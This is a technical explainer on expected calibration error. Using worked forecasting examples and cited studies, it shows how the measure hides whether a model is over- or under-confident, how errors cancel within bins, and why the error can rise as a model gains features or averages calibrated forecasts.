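# Expected calibration error: why it can rise as a model gains features, and why it cannot tell under-confidence from over-confidence

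## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model's stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. If a model assigns 80% to each answer in a large batch and 80% of them are right, that batch adds nothing to the error. If only 70% are right, the batch increases it. ECE counts the size of each mismatch but not its direction, so an under-confident model can score the same as an over-confident one. A model that receives more information about each case can also become more accurate and still get a worse ECE. Both properties are easier to understand after separating calibration, which ECE tries to measure, from the other qualities a forecast can have.

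### The terms

The simplest setting is a yes-or-no question about many cases, such as whether it will rain on each day of the year. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so rainy days are class 1 and dry days are class 0. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of the event as a number between 0 and 1, so a 60% chance of rain is 0.6. A feature is one piece of information about a case that the model receives before it predicts, such as the air pressure that morning.

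The usual way to turn a forecast into a yes-or-no prediction is to pick the class with more than half of the probability. Accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are correct, so 78 correct predictions of "rain" or "dry" in 100 days give an accuracy of 78%. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the predicted class, so with two classes it is never below 0.5. A 0.3 chance of rain is a prediction of "dry" with confidence 0.7.

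A model is over-confident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy (90% sure, right 80% of the time) and under-confident when its confidence is lower (70% sure, right 85% of the time). The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, which gives +0.10 in the first example and −0.15 in the second. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) uses the same order, but some papers reverse it.

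The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that a random case where the event happened got a higher score than a random case where it did not, with ties counting half. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every rain forecast in a year's record would leave it unchanged, even though the probabilities would then be badly wrong. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, therefore use AUC to study a model's predictive signal separately from its calibration.

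### The definition of calibration

Write Y for the outcome, X for the features, and f(X) for the probability of class 1 that the model outputs. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y=1 | f(X)=p) = p.

A model is calibrated if, for every probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases to which the model gave probability p. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) introduces the idea with the example that it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain. Because calibration is a property of groups of cases, a single day's weather cannot confirm or refute a forecast of 60%.

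The definition of calibration includes neither accuracy nor AUC, and both can be perfect while calibration is poor. For example, a forecaster who gives a 0.55 chance of rain before every rainy day and 0.45 before every dry one has an accuracy of 100%. The AUC is 1 because every rainy day gets a higher chance of rain than every dry day. But the forecaster's confidence is 0.55 on every day, so the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) is −0.45, which is about as under-confident as a two-class forecaster can be.

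*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared a small, older image classifier (a 5-layer LeNet) with a much deeper one (a 110-layer ResNet) on photographs in 100 categories. The LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Calibration does not measure refinement, also called sharpness or resolution, which is how well a forecast separates cases with different outcomes, regardless of the probabilities it assigns them. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) measures refinement as the variance, across forecasts, of how often the event follows each forecast. For example, if rain is equally common after every forecast, the variance is zero.

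### The forecaster who always states the base rate

Suppose it rains on 30 of every 100 days in some town, and a forecaster there says "30%" every day. He is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days when he gives that forecast. But his AUC is 0.5, since every pair of days is a tie, and his refinement is zero. The same can happen with more classes. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a model that labels each of ten pictures "cat" with confidence 0.7. Seven of them are cats, so its ECE is 0.

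The harm this does depends on how people use the forecast. In an umbrella example from Höltgen (2026), *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting caught without one in the rain is a loss of 3. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with an umbrella and 3p without one, so carrying one is better whenever p is above 0.25. The base-rate forecaster's listeners therefore carry an umbrella every day and lose 70 over 100 days, compared with 90 if they never carried one.

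A neighbour forecasts rain using a barometer. Pressure is low on 40 of the 100 days, and it rains on 24 of those. Pressure is high on the other 60, and it rains on 6. She gives a 0.6 chance of rain on low-pressure days and 0.1 on the rest, so she is perfectly calibrated too. Her listeners carry umbrellas on 40 days, 16 of them dry, and get wet on 6 days. With a loss of 1 for each umbrella carried on a dry day and 3 for each day they get wet, their total loss is 16 + 18 = 34. Her calibration error is zero, the same as that of the man who says 0.3 every day, so a calibration test cannot distinguish their forecasts.

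A forecaster who makes predictions one after another can achieve calibration by using a randomised procedure, without knowing anything about what generates the outcomes. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes from this that calibration is not necessarily a meaningful test of expertise.

Calibration is still worth having. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that a person who treats a calibrated forecast as if it were the true probability does at least as well, on average, as anyone else whose decisions use only that forecast. But this guarantee only compares ways of using the same forecast, and a forecast that never changes is very little help in making decisions.

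### What happens when features arrive

The barometer forecaster was calibrated because she stated the true frequency of rain for each pressure reading. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) prove more generally, in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, that the true conditional probability of an event, given any features or any function of them, is a calibrated forecast.

Let q(S) be the true probability of the event given the features S. The cases where q(S) = p may include many different combinations of features, but the event happens at rate p within each combination, so it happens at rate p across all of them. This makes q(S) calibrated whichever features S contains. It is the best possible forecast if S contains every available feature, and the base rate if S is empty. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, adds the converse, that every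 calibrated forecast is the true conditional probability given some body of information, even if that information is only the forecast itself.

The result also covers hiding a feature. Suppose a second neighbour has the barometer and a wind vane, and states the true frequency of rain for each combination of readings. Of the 40 low-pressure days, 20 have a west wind and it rains on 18 of them (0.9), while 20 have an east wind and it rains on 6 (0.3). Of the 60 high-pressure days, 20 have a west wind and it rains on 4 (0.2), while 40 have an east wind and it rains on 2 (0.05). To remove the wind vane, we average her forecasts at each pressure, and each wind direction must count in proportion to how often it occurs at that pressure. This gives (20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.3) / 40 = 0.6 for low pressure and (20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.05) / 60 = 0.1 for high pressure, which are the barometer forecaster's numbers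 and are calibrated.

| What the forecaster knows | Forecasts (number of days) | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUC | Variance of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the base rate | 0.3 (100) | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pressure | 0.6 (40), 0.1 (60) | 78% | 78% | 0.79 | 0.060 |
| Pressure and wind | 0.9 (20), 0.3 (20), 0.2 (20), 0.05 (40) | 86% | 86% | 0.87 | 0.099 |

All three forecasters have a true calibration error of exactly zero, and everything else in the table improves as the forecasters get more information.

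On a low-pressure day with an east wind, one neighbour says 0.6 and the other says 0.3, and both are calibrated. Gopalan and Hu point out that such forecasts don't contradict each other, because each neighbour is averaging over a different set of days.

To stay calibrated, a model must also raise its confidence as its accuracy rises. With few features the outcome is quite uncertain, so a calibrated forecast must stay near the base rate. As useful features are added, the forecasts must spread further from it. Satopää shows that the variance of calibrated forecasts can only grow or stay level as information accumulates, up to the variance of the outcome itself. In the rain example that limit is 0.21, and reaching it would take perfect foresight. A model that learns to pick the right class more often without raising its confidence to match has become under-confident.

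More information cannot worsen an ideal forecaster's expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule, either. Such a rule gives the best expected score only to a forecaster who states the true probability. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that the expected score improves whenever added information changes the forecast. A particular decision may still gain nothing. The wind vane, for example, doesn't change the umbrella decision, because it splits the 0.6 forecast into 0.9 and 0.3, both still above 0.25, and the 0.1 forecast into 0.2 and 0.05, both still below it.

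So new features need not raise calibration error. If a real model's error rises when it receives them, the cause is either how the model turns the features into probabilities or how the error is measured. Höltgen notes that calibration is harder to achieve with more informative predictions, and the rain example suggests one reason. The base-rate forecaster estimates one probability from 100 days of records, while the forecaster with pressure and wind estimates four, each from 20 or 40 days. With ten yes-or-no features, there would be 1,024 probabilities to estimate.

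### Class 1 or the favoured class

The definition above checks the probability of class 1. Much of the machine-learning literature instead checks the confidence in the favoured class, for example whether 80% of all answers with confidence 0.8 are right. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration this way. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call it confidence calibration and complain of a "perplexing variety of names" for the various notions of calibration.

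With two classes, a model whose class 1 probabilities are calibrated also has calibrated class 0 probabilities. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) includes the proof, which uses the fact that an event that happens in a fraction p of cases fails to happen in the remaining 1 − p. Checking confidence is different, because a model can be over-confident when its class 1 probability is too low. Suppose a model gives class 1 a probability of 0.3, and class 1 is correct 40% of the time. The 0.3 is too low, but the model predicts class 0 with confidence 0.7 and is right only 60% of the time, so it is over-confident.

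| Forecast for class 1 | Event happens | As a class 1 probability | Confidence and accuracy | As a confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | too low | 0.7 and 60% | over-confident |
| 0.3 | 20% | too high | 0.7 and 80% | under-confident |
| 0.7 | 60% | too high | 0.7 and 60% | over-confident |
| 0.7 | 80% | too low | 0.7 and 80% | under-confident |

If a model's predicted probability of class 1 is too high, the model is over-confident when that probability is above 0.5 but under-confident when it is below 0.5, where the model predicts class 0. Simeone gives an example of an accurate but miscalibrated predictor that over-estimates the probability of class 1 up to 0.5 and under-estimates it beyond. Both errors make the predictor under-confident.

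A model can also pass one check and fail the other. With two classes, calibrated class 1 probabilities guarantee calibrated confidence, but the reverse is not true, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues say in passing that the conditions are equivalent. Suppose a model gives class 1 a probability of 0.3 in 100 cases, 40 of which are class 1, and 0.7 in another 100, 80 of which are class 1. Both probabilities are too low by 0.1. But the model's confidence is 0.7 in all 200 cases, and its favoured class is right in 60 + 80 = 140 of them, exactly 70%. The confidence check pools the over-confident class 0 predictions with the under-confident class 1 predictions, so the errors cancel.

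The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) likewise treats the two versions of ECE as different measures, even on two-class problems. Cruz and colleagues group cases by the probability of class 1, while Guo and colleagues group them by confidence, so an ECE of 0.05 means something different in each set of published results.

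## How binned expected calibration error is computed and where the direction is lost

An exact measurement of confidence calibration would take every confidence value that a model outputs, find how often the model is right at that value, and average the distances between the two. Writing C for the confidence, this is

E[ |P(the favoured class is correct | C) − C| ].

Guo and colleagues point out that we cannot compute this number from a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously. Among 10,000 photographs, only one may have a confidence of 0.8314, and the model's answer for that photograph is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Papers report this binned version of ECE.

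### The steps

The calculation needs two things for each of n predictions: the confidence, and whether the favoured class was correct.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width. With ten bins, these run from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and a confidence exactly on a boundary goes into the lower bin.
2. Put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each bin, find the mean confidence and the accuracy.
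4. Subtract the accuracy from the mean confidence, which gives the bin's signed gap.
5. Take the absolute value, which removes the minus sign if there is one.
6. Multiply each result by the bin's share of the n predictions, and add up the products.

If B_m is the m-th bin and |B_m| is the number of predictions in it, the formula is

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |conf(B_m) − acc(B_m)|, summed over m = 1, …, M.

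Guo and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, but the absolute value is the same. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum, and in a two-class problem all the bins below 0.5 are empty.

Pavlovic computes the ECE for nine predictions by a model that classifies inputs as cats, dogs or toads, using five bins. The bin above 0.8 holds three of the predictions, two correct ones at 0.83 and 0.85 and a wrong one at 0.92. Their mean confidence is 0.867 and their accuracy is 0.667, so the gap is 0.2. Weighted by 3/9, the bin's share of the predictions, this gap adds 0.067 to the total. The other two occupied bins have much smaller gaps, and the ECE is 0.104.

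### Where the measure came from

Comparing forecasts with frequencies bin by bin is older than ECE. Forecasters were already using reliability diagrams in the 1980s. These plot the observed frequency in each bin against the mean forecast, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) introduced two numbers to summarise such a diagram, using ten bins. ECE is the average gap between observed frequency and mean forecast, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin.

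*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), by the same authors, is the paper researchers usually cite for ECE. It repeats the definition and uses it to test a new recalibration method. Both papers deal with yes-or-no problems and measure the calibration of the predicted probability of the positive class, by binning that probability and comparing it with the fraction of positive cases in each bin.

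Guo and colleagues applied the formula to the confidence in the predicted class, so that it works for any number of classes. They used 15 bins and made ECE their main measure in a large comparison of neural networks that classified images and documents. Most of the networks had an ECE between 4% and 10% before recalibration. On photographs in 100 categories, the 5-layer LeNet scored 4.85% and the 110-layer ResNet 16.53%. The ResNet was over-confident, which can be seen in its average confidence and reliability diagram but not in its ECE.

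Nine years later, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) wrote in *Beyond ECE* that the measure "has become the standard", and criticised it at length.

### One hundred predictions

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins. It gets 15 of 20 right at a mean confidence of 0.65, 24 of 30 right at 0.85, and 45 of 50 right at 0.95.

| Mean confidence | Predictions | Accuracy | Signed gap | Share × signed gap | Share × absolute gap |
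|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 20 | 0.75 | −0.10 | −0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 0.80 | +0.05 | +0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.90 | +0.05 | +0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.86 (all) | 100 | 0.84 | +0.02 | +0.020 | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.06. The overall signed gap is +0.02, because the mean confidence is 0.86 and the model is right 84 times.

After step 4, the signed gaps in the table still show that the model is under-confident at 0.65 and over-confident at 0.85 and 0.95. Step 5 takes absolute values, so −0.10 and +0.10 both become 0.10 and the direction can't be recovered in later steps. Averaging the signed gaps with the same weights would give +0.02, the overall signed gap, whereas averaging their absolute values gives 0.06.

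Many different models therefore have an ECE of 0.06. With the confidences fixed, each bin's accuracy can lie either above or below its mean confidence by the amount in the table. If every bin is over-confident, the model gets 11, 24 and 45 answers right, an accuracy of 80%, and the overall signed gap is +0.06. If every bin is under-confident, it gets 15, 27 and 50 right, an accuracy of 92%, and the gap is −0.06. There are eight combinations in all, and they all have the same ECE.

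A model that is always 90% confident and right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.1. So does a model that is always 70% confident and right 80% of the time. Calibrating them would mean lowering the first model's confidence and raising the second's.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the ECE of three language models and noted that a nonzero value can mix over-confidence and under-confidence. They used calibration diagrams to find the direction. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 tended to be over-confident on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o was somewhat under-confident on short trivia questions.

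Step 5 also leaves out where on the scale a gap occurs. The bins at 0.85 and 0.95 both have a gap of +0.05. At 0.85 the model's confidence implies 15 errors in 100 answers, and the model makes 20. At 0.95 its confidence implies 5 errors, and it makes 10, twice as many. Martin-Maroto and colleagues argue for this reason that a gap should be measured relative to 1 minus the confidence. That would make the gap at 0.95 larger than the one at 0.85, while ECE treats them as equal.

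### The overall gap sets a minimum

In the example the ECE (0.06) is larger than the overall signed gap (0.02). It can never be smaller than the size of that gap, and the proof is short. Let w_m be the share of predictions in bin m, and g_m the signed gap there. Multiplying each bin's mean confidence by its share and adding up gives the mean confidence over all predictions, and the same is true of accuracy. So the overall signed gap G is

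G = Σ w_m g_m.

The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, because terms with opposite signs partly cancel. Therefore

|G| = |Σ w_m g_m| ≤ Σ w_m |g_m| = ECE.

The ECE equals |G| when all the bins err in the same direction. If no bin is under-confident, every |g_m| is g_m and the ECE is G. If no bin is over-confident, every |g_m| is −g_m and the ECE is −G. If some bins err one way and some the other, the ECE is strictly larger than |G|. Since |G| depends only on mean confidence and accuracy, any two sets of bins give the same ECE as long as all the bins in each set err in the same direction.

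Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove the inequality for the exact, unbinned error, in a form that looks quite different. They write o for the average confidence on wrong predictions and u for the average of 1 minus the confidence on correct ones, and show that

|o × P(wrong) − u × P(right)| ≤ ECE.

The expression between the bars is mean confidence minus accuracy. To check this on the 100 predictions, suppose each one has exactly its bin's mean confidence. The wrong answers are 5 at 0.65, 6 at 0.85 and 5 at 0.95, and their confidences add up to 13.1. For the 84 right answers, the gaps between confidence and 1 add up to 11.1. The difference is 2.0, or 0.02 per prediction. Wenger and colleagues call o over-confidence and u under-confidence, but these are not the usual meanings, since a perfectly calibrated model that is always 80%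 confident has o = 0.8 and u = 0.2.

ECE is the sum of the contributions from over-confident bins and under-confident bins, and the signed gap G is the first contribution minus the second. The over-confident part is therefore (ECE + G) / 2 and the under-confident part is (ECE − G) / 2. In the example these are 0.04 and 0.02, which matches the table. *V-ECE* (2026) proves the corresponding split for the unbinned error. If a paper reports mean confidence and accuracy alongside its ECE, readers can work out how much of the error lies in each direction, at least as far as the bins can resolve it.

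### A model that errs in one direction only

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports the case of equality in Laya, a small open model that answers multiple-choice, true-or-false and scoring questions about business records such as invoices and security incidents. Nandakishore tested one released checkpoint (a saved version of the trained model) on 2,000 questions. Another AI model supplied the reference answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

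The mean confidence was 0.553 and the accuracy 0.767, so the signed gap was −0.214. Every occupied bin was under-confident, with gaps from −0.065 to −0.275. Nandakishore got the same ECE, 0.21423, with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins and with bins that each held the same number of predictions.

The equality also holds across the three kinds of question. The ECE was 0.255 on the 600 multiple-choice questions, 0.194 on the 600 true-or-false ones and 0.199 on the 800 scoring ones. Weighted by the number of questions, these average to 0.214, the same as the pooled figure. The two would not generally match for a model with errors in both directions, because pooling could cancel some of the errors.

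The model's published description reported an ECE of 0.213, which Nandakishore reproduced almost exactly. But the description treated the problem as over-confidence, while Nandakishore's measurements showed that the model was under-confident. The released software divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence by making the probabilities more even, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The checkpoint came with temperatures between 1.25 and 1.98 for the test questions. Nandakishore fitted a single temperature on half of the test cases and got 0.47, which reduced the ECE on the other half from 0.204 to 0.037. Someone who saw only the 0.213 and assumed over-confidence would have raised the temperature further and made the error worse.

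Nandakishore also quotes figures for JEV, a commercial system that the benchmark's maintainers ran on the same test cases. Its ECE was 0.144, but its signed gap was only +0.023. If both figures come from the same predictions, JEV has sizeable errors in both directions, with over-confident bins contributing about 0.084 to its ECE and under-confident bins about 0.061. The signed gap alone would make JEV look nearly calibrated, while ECE alone would make it look like a milder version of Laya.

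The direction of a model's miscalibration can also depend on the kind of question. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports both the signed gap and the ECE for different groups of Laya's answers. On 681 multiple-choice questions with three to five options, the gap was −0.054 and the ECE was 0.054, just above the 0.052 that a perfectly calibrated model could reach by chance. On 270 questions with eleven or more options, Laya was 94.7% confident on average and right 72.2% of the time, so the gap was +0.225 and the ECE was 0.225.

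Pooling these two groups would give an overall signed gap of about +0.025. The pooled ECE would be between 0.025 and 0.103, depending on how often under-confident answers from one group shared bins with over-confident answers from the other.

The result about bins also implies that if a model's ECE changes with the number of bins, its measured errors cannot all have the same sign. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the model's ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly stated a confidence of 90, 95 or 100 out of 100, so a small move in a bin boundary could shift a large share of the answers. If every bin had been over-confident under both choices, moving those answers would not have changed the ECE.

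### Errors that cancel inside a bin

ECE takes the absolute value once for each bin, after averaging, so over-confident and under-confident predictions in the same bin can offset each other and make the ECE too low.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 0.82 and gets 46 right, and it gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.88 and gets 39 right. It is under-confident by 0.10 on the first group and over-confident by 0.10 on the second. With ten equal-width bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, a boundary at 0.85 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.10.

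Splitting a bin either raises the ECE or leaves it unchanged. The signed gap in the original bin is a weighted average of the signed gaps in its two parts, so its absolute value can't exceed the weighted average of their absolute values. In Pavlovic's nine predictions, replacing five bins with ten separates the wrong answer at 0.92 from the right ones at 0.83 and 0.85, and the ECE rises from 0.104 to 0.176. The overall signed gap stays at +0.049.

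For any fixed set of bins and any model whose output varies continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, construct data on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. For example, all the forecasts might lie close to 0.5 and fall in the same bin, with the event always happening after half of those forecast values and never after the other half. The average forecast in the bin then matches how often the event happens, although almost every forecast value is wrong by nearly 0.5. Kumar, Liang and Ma also prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true error.

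Kumar and colleagues then looked for the effect in practice. They recalibrated an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, using 20,000 images, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 others. The error was around 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. These figures use squared gaps, but the pattern was the same with absolute ones. The construction with the 0.49 error is artificial, and I would not expect anything like it in a trained network. The ImageNet result is the relevant one for reading published numbers, because Guo and colleagues made 15 bins a popular choice.

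Modern networks are prone to this because their confidences bunch together near 1. Wenger and colleagues found that most of the confidences of their image networks fell into one or two of 15 bins, so they used 100 bins instead. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) calls the cancellation "internal compensation" and describes a related problem. In one network, the bin from 0.9 to 1 had a gap of only 0.0215. Most predictions in that bin were above 0.98, where the error was small, so the bin's average masked a large error between 0.9 and 0.96. This can happen without any cancellation, because a small group with a large gap has little weight in the average of a wide bin.

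Errors can also cancel when populations are mixed. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, computes calibration error separately for each held-out group of images and averages the results. Cancer was more common in some groups than in others, and pooling them would have let over-estimates in one offset under-estimates in another.

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) lists cancellation inside bins as a weakness of ECE, and separately criticizes existing calibration measures for not showing whether a model is over-confident or under-confident. Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but do not recover the sign, because step 5 still applies to every bin.

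Narrower bins also hold fewer predictions each, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy add more to the ECE. If each prediction had its own bin, a perfectly calibrated model that is always 80% confident would have a gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.2 on each right answer and 0.8 on each wrong one, for an ECE of 0.32.

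## Why the error can rise when a model gains features

If a yes-or-no event happens in half of all cases, a model with no features gives every case a probability of 0.5. It is right half the time, so its confidence equals its accuracy and its ECE is 0. The model then gains one feature, a reading that is high in half of the cases and low in the rest. The event happens in 90% of cases with a high reading and 10% of cases with a low one. The model learns the direction of the effect but underestimates its size, giving a probability of 0.6 after a high reading and 0.4 after a low one. Its predicted class is now right 90% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 in every case, so the ECE is 0.3.

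The model is better with the feature. It makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases instead of 50, and its Brier score also improves. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. It is 0.5² = 0.25 without the feature and 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.18 with it. A model that used the feature fully would have predicted 0.9 and 0.1, giving an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.09. The ECE rose because this model used the feature only partially.

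When all the bins err in the same direction, an under-confident model's ECE rises if its accuracy improves by more than its confidence, as in this example, and an over-confident model's ECE rises if its confidence grows by more than its accuracy. New features can cause either change, depending on how the model combines them. A measured ECE can also rise by chance because a test set is finite, but the worked examples below avoid this by using exact frequencies.

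### Accuracy improves and confidence stays put

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If its accuracy is a, all its answers fall in one bin and

ECE = |a − q|.

The Brier score of the same model is a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q², which simplifies to q² + a(1 − 2q). For any q above 0.5 this falls in a straight line as accuracy rises. The ECE falls only until accuracy reaches q, and then it climbs again. With q = 0.8:

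| Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Suppose new features raise this model's accuracy from 75% to 90% while its confidence stays at 80%. It goes from over-confident by 0.05 to under-confident by 0.10, so its ECE doubles. If its accuracy had instead risen from 70% to 90%, its ECE would be the same before and after, and someone tracking only ECE would conclude that its calibration had not changed.

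Few models give exactly the same confidence every time, so Yang and colleagues also treat a looser case. They compare two models whose confidences have the same distribution on right answers, with mean μ₁, and the same distribution on wrong answers, with mean μ₀. The models differ only in how often they are right. Mean confidence is then aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀. If every occupied bin is over-confident, the ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy:

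ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

The term in brackets can't be negative, because μ₁ is at most 1. Higher accuracy therefore cannot raise the ECE of a model that is over-confident in every bin, as long as its confidence on right and on wrong answers stays fixed. Yang and colleagues present this as a simplified limiting case, since real language models differ in more than accuracy. In their tests, the more accurate of two language models usually had the lower ECE, as the formula would suggest for over-confident models.

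Their proposition covers over-confidence only. The mirror case below is not theirs, but it takes just a change of sign in their proof. If every occupied bin is under-confident, the ECE is accuracy minus mean confidence, so

ECE = a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀) − μ₀.

Now the ECE rises with accuracy, at a rate of 1 − μ₁ + μ₀. Suppose a model's mean confidence is 0.75 when it is right (μ₁) and 0.65 when it is wrong (μ₀). The ECE then rises by 0.9 percentage points for each point of accuracy. At 80% accuracy the mean confidence is 0.73 and the ECE is 0.07. At 90% accuracy the mean confidence is 0.74 and the ECE is 0.16. Mean confidence rises because the model is right more often and is more confident when it is right, but it rises by only one percentage point while accuracy rises by ten. For its mean confidence to match 90% accuracy with the same gap between right and wrong answers, the model would need a mean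 confidence of 0.91 when right and 0.81 when wrong.

The condition that every bin be under-confident only has to hold for the less accurate of the two models. Each wrong answer in a bin adds its confidence to the sum of the gaps there, and each right answer subtracts 1 minus its confidence. If accuracy rises while the two confidence distributions stay fixed, there are fewer wrong answers and more right ones, so every bin moves towards under-confidence, and a bin that is already under-confident stays so.

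The same argument extends to models with errors in both directions. Each bin's contribution to the ECE is the absolute value of a quantity that changes linearly with accuracy, and a sum of such absolute values can't rise and then fall. The ECE of such a model may therefore fall at first as accuracy increases, but once it starts to rise, it keeps rising.

The rise in ECE depends on confidence responding too little to the new features. Guo and colleagues' ResNet is so over-confident that a moderate gain in accuracy alone would lower its ECE. Laya is already under-confident in every occupied bin. If it learned to answer more questions correctly while its confidence on right answers and its confidence on wrong answers both stayed the same, its ECE would rise.

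### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Confidence can also fall below accuracy when every part of the forecast is calibrated and only the method of combining them is flawed. The three-signal example below shows how.

Suppose an event happens in half of all cases. Three signals each point to "yes" or "no", and each is right 80% of the time whether or not the event happens. Their mistakes are independent. A forecaster who sees one signal and gives a probability of 0.8 after a "yes" and 0.2 after a "no" has an accuracy of 0.80, an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16.

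Now suppose there are three such forecasters, one for each signal, and someone averages their probabilities. If all three signals point to "yes", the average is 0.8. If two point to "yes" and one to "no", it is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.6. All three signals are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, and exactly one is right in the remaining 9.6%. In 1,000 cases that gives:

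| Signals | Cases | Majority right | Accuracy | Confidence of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 520 | 512 | 0.985 | 0.80 |
| Two against one | 480 | 384 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The averaged forecast is right in 896 of the 1,000 cases. It is under-confident by 0.185 in the first row and 0.20 in the second, so its ECE is 0.52 × 0.185 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.192. Its Brier score is 0.122, better than a single forecaster's 0.16.

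The correct way to combine the signals is to multiply odds. A signal that is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to point to "yes" when the event happens as when it doesn't, so each "yes" multiplies the odds of the event by 4 and each "no" divides them by 4. The odds start at 1 to 1. Three "yes" signals make them 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65 = 0.985, while two "yes" signals and one "no" make them 4 to 1, or 0.8. These probabilities match the accuracies in the table, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score falls further, to 0.085. The average is wrong because it ignores the agreement among the signals, which is itself evidence. If three people have separate reasons for being 80% sure of the same thing, they should be much more than 80% sure after comparing notes.

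Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this is unavoidable. Any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness (the exception is the trivial average that puts all its weight on one forecast). For two forecasts, a short calculation shows why they cannot stay calibrated. Let p₁ and p₂ be calibrated forecasts, Y the outcome, and p = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂ their average. Among the cases with a particular value of p₁, Y averages to that same value, so E[Yp₁] = E[p₁²], and likewise for p₂. If p were calibrated too, E[Yp] would equal E[p²]. Multiplying out the squares gives instead

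E[Yp] − E[p²] = w(1 − w) × E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

The right-hand side is positive whenever both forecasts have some weight and they sometimes disagree. Since p has the right overall average, a positive difference means the event happens more often than p implies when p is high, and less often when p is low. With a base rate of 0.5, this is under-confidence. The difference grows with the disagreement between the forecasts, so averaging does the most harm when the forecasters know different things.

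*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Hora (2004) with proving that a nontrivial average of two calibrated density forecasts, which spread probability over a range of numbers, is uncalibrated. It also cites earlier work by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) on the discrete case.

Adding more signals to the three-signal example makes the effect larger. Each new signal is as accurate as the others and makes independent mistakes, and the forecast is always the plain average. With two signals, the average is 0.5 when they disagree, so the model has to guess.

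| Signals averaged | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.704 | 0.096 | 0.131 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.704 | 0.192 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.689 | 0.253 | 0.114 |
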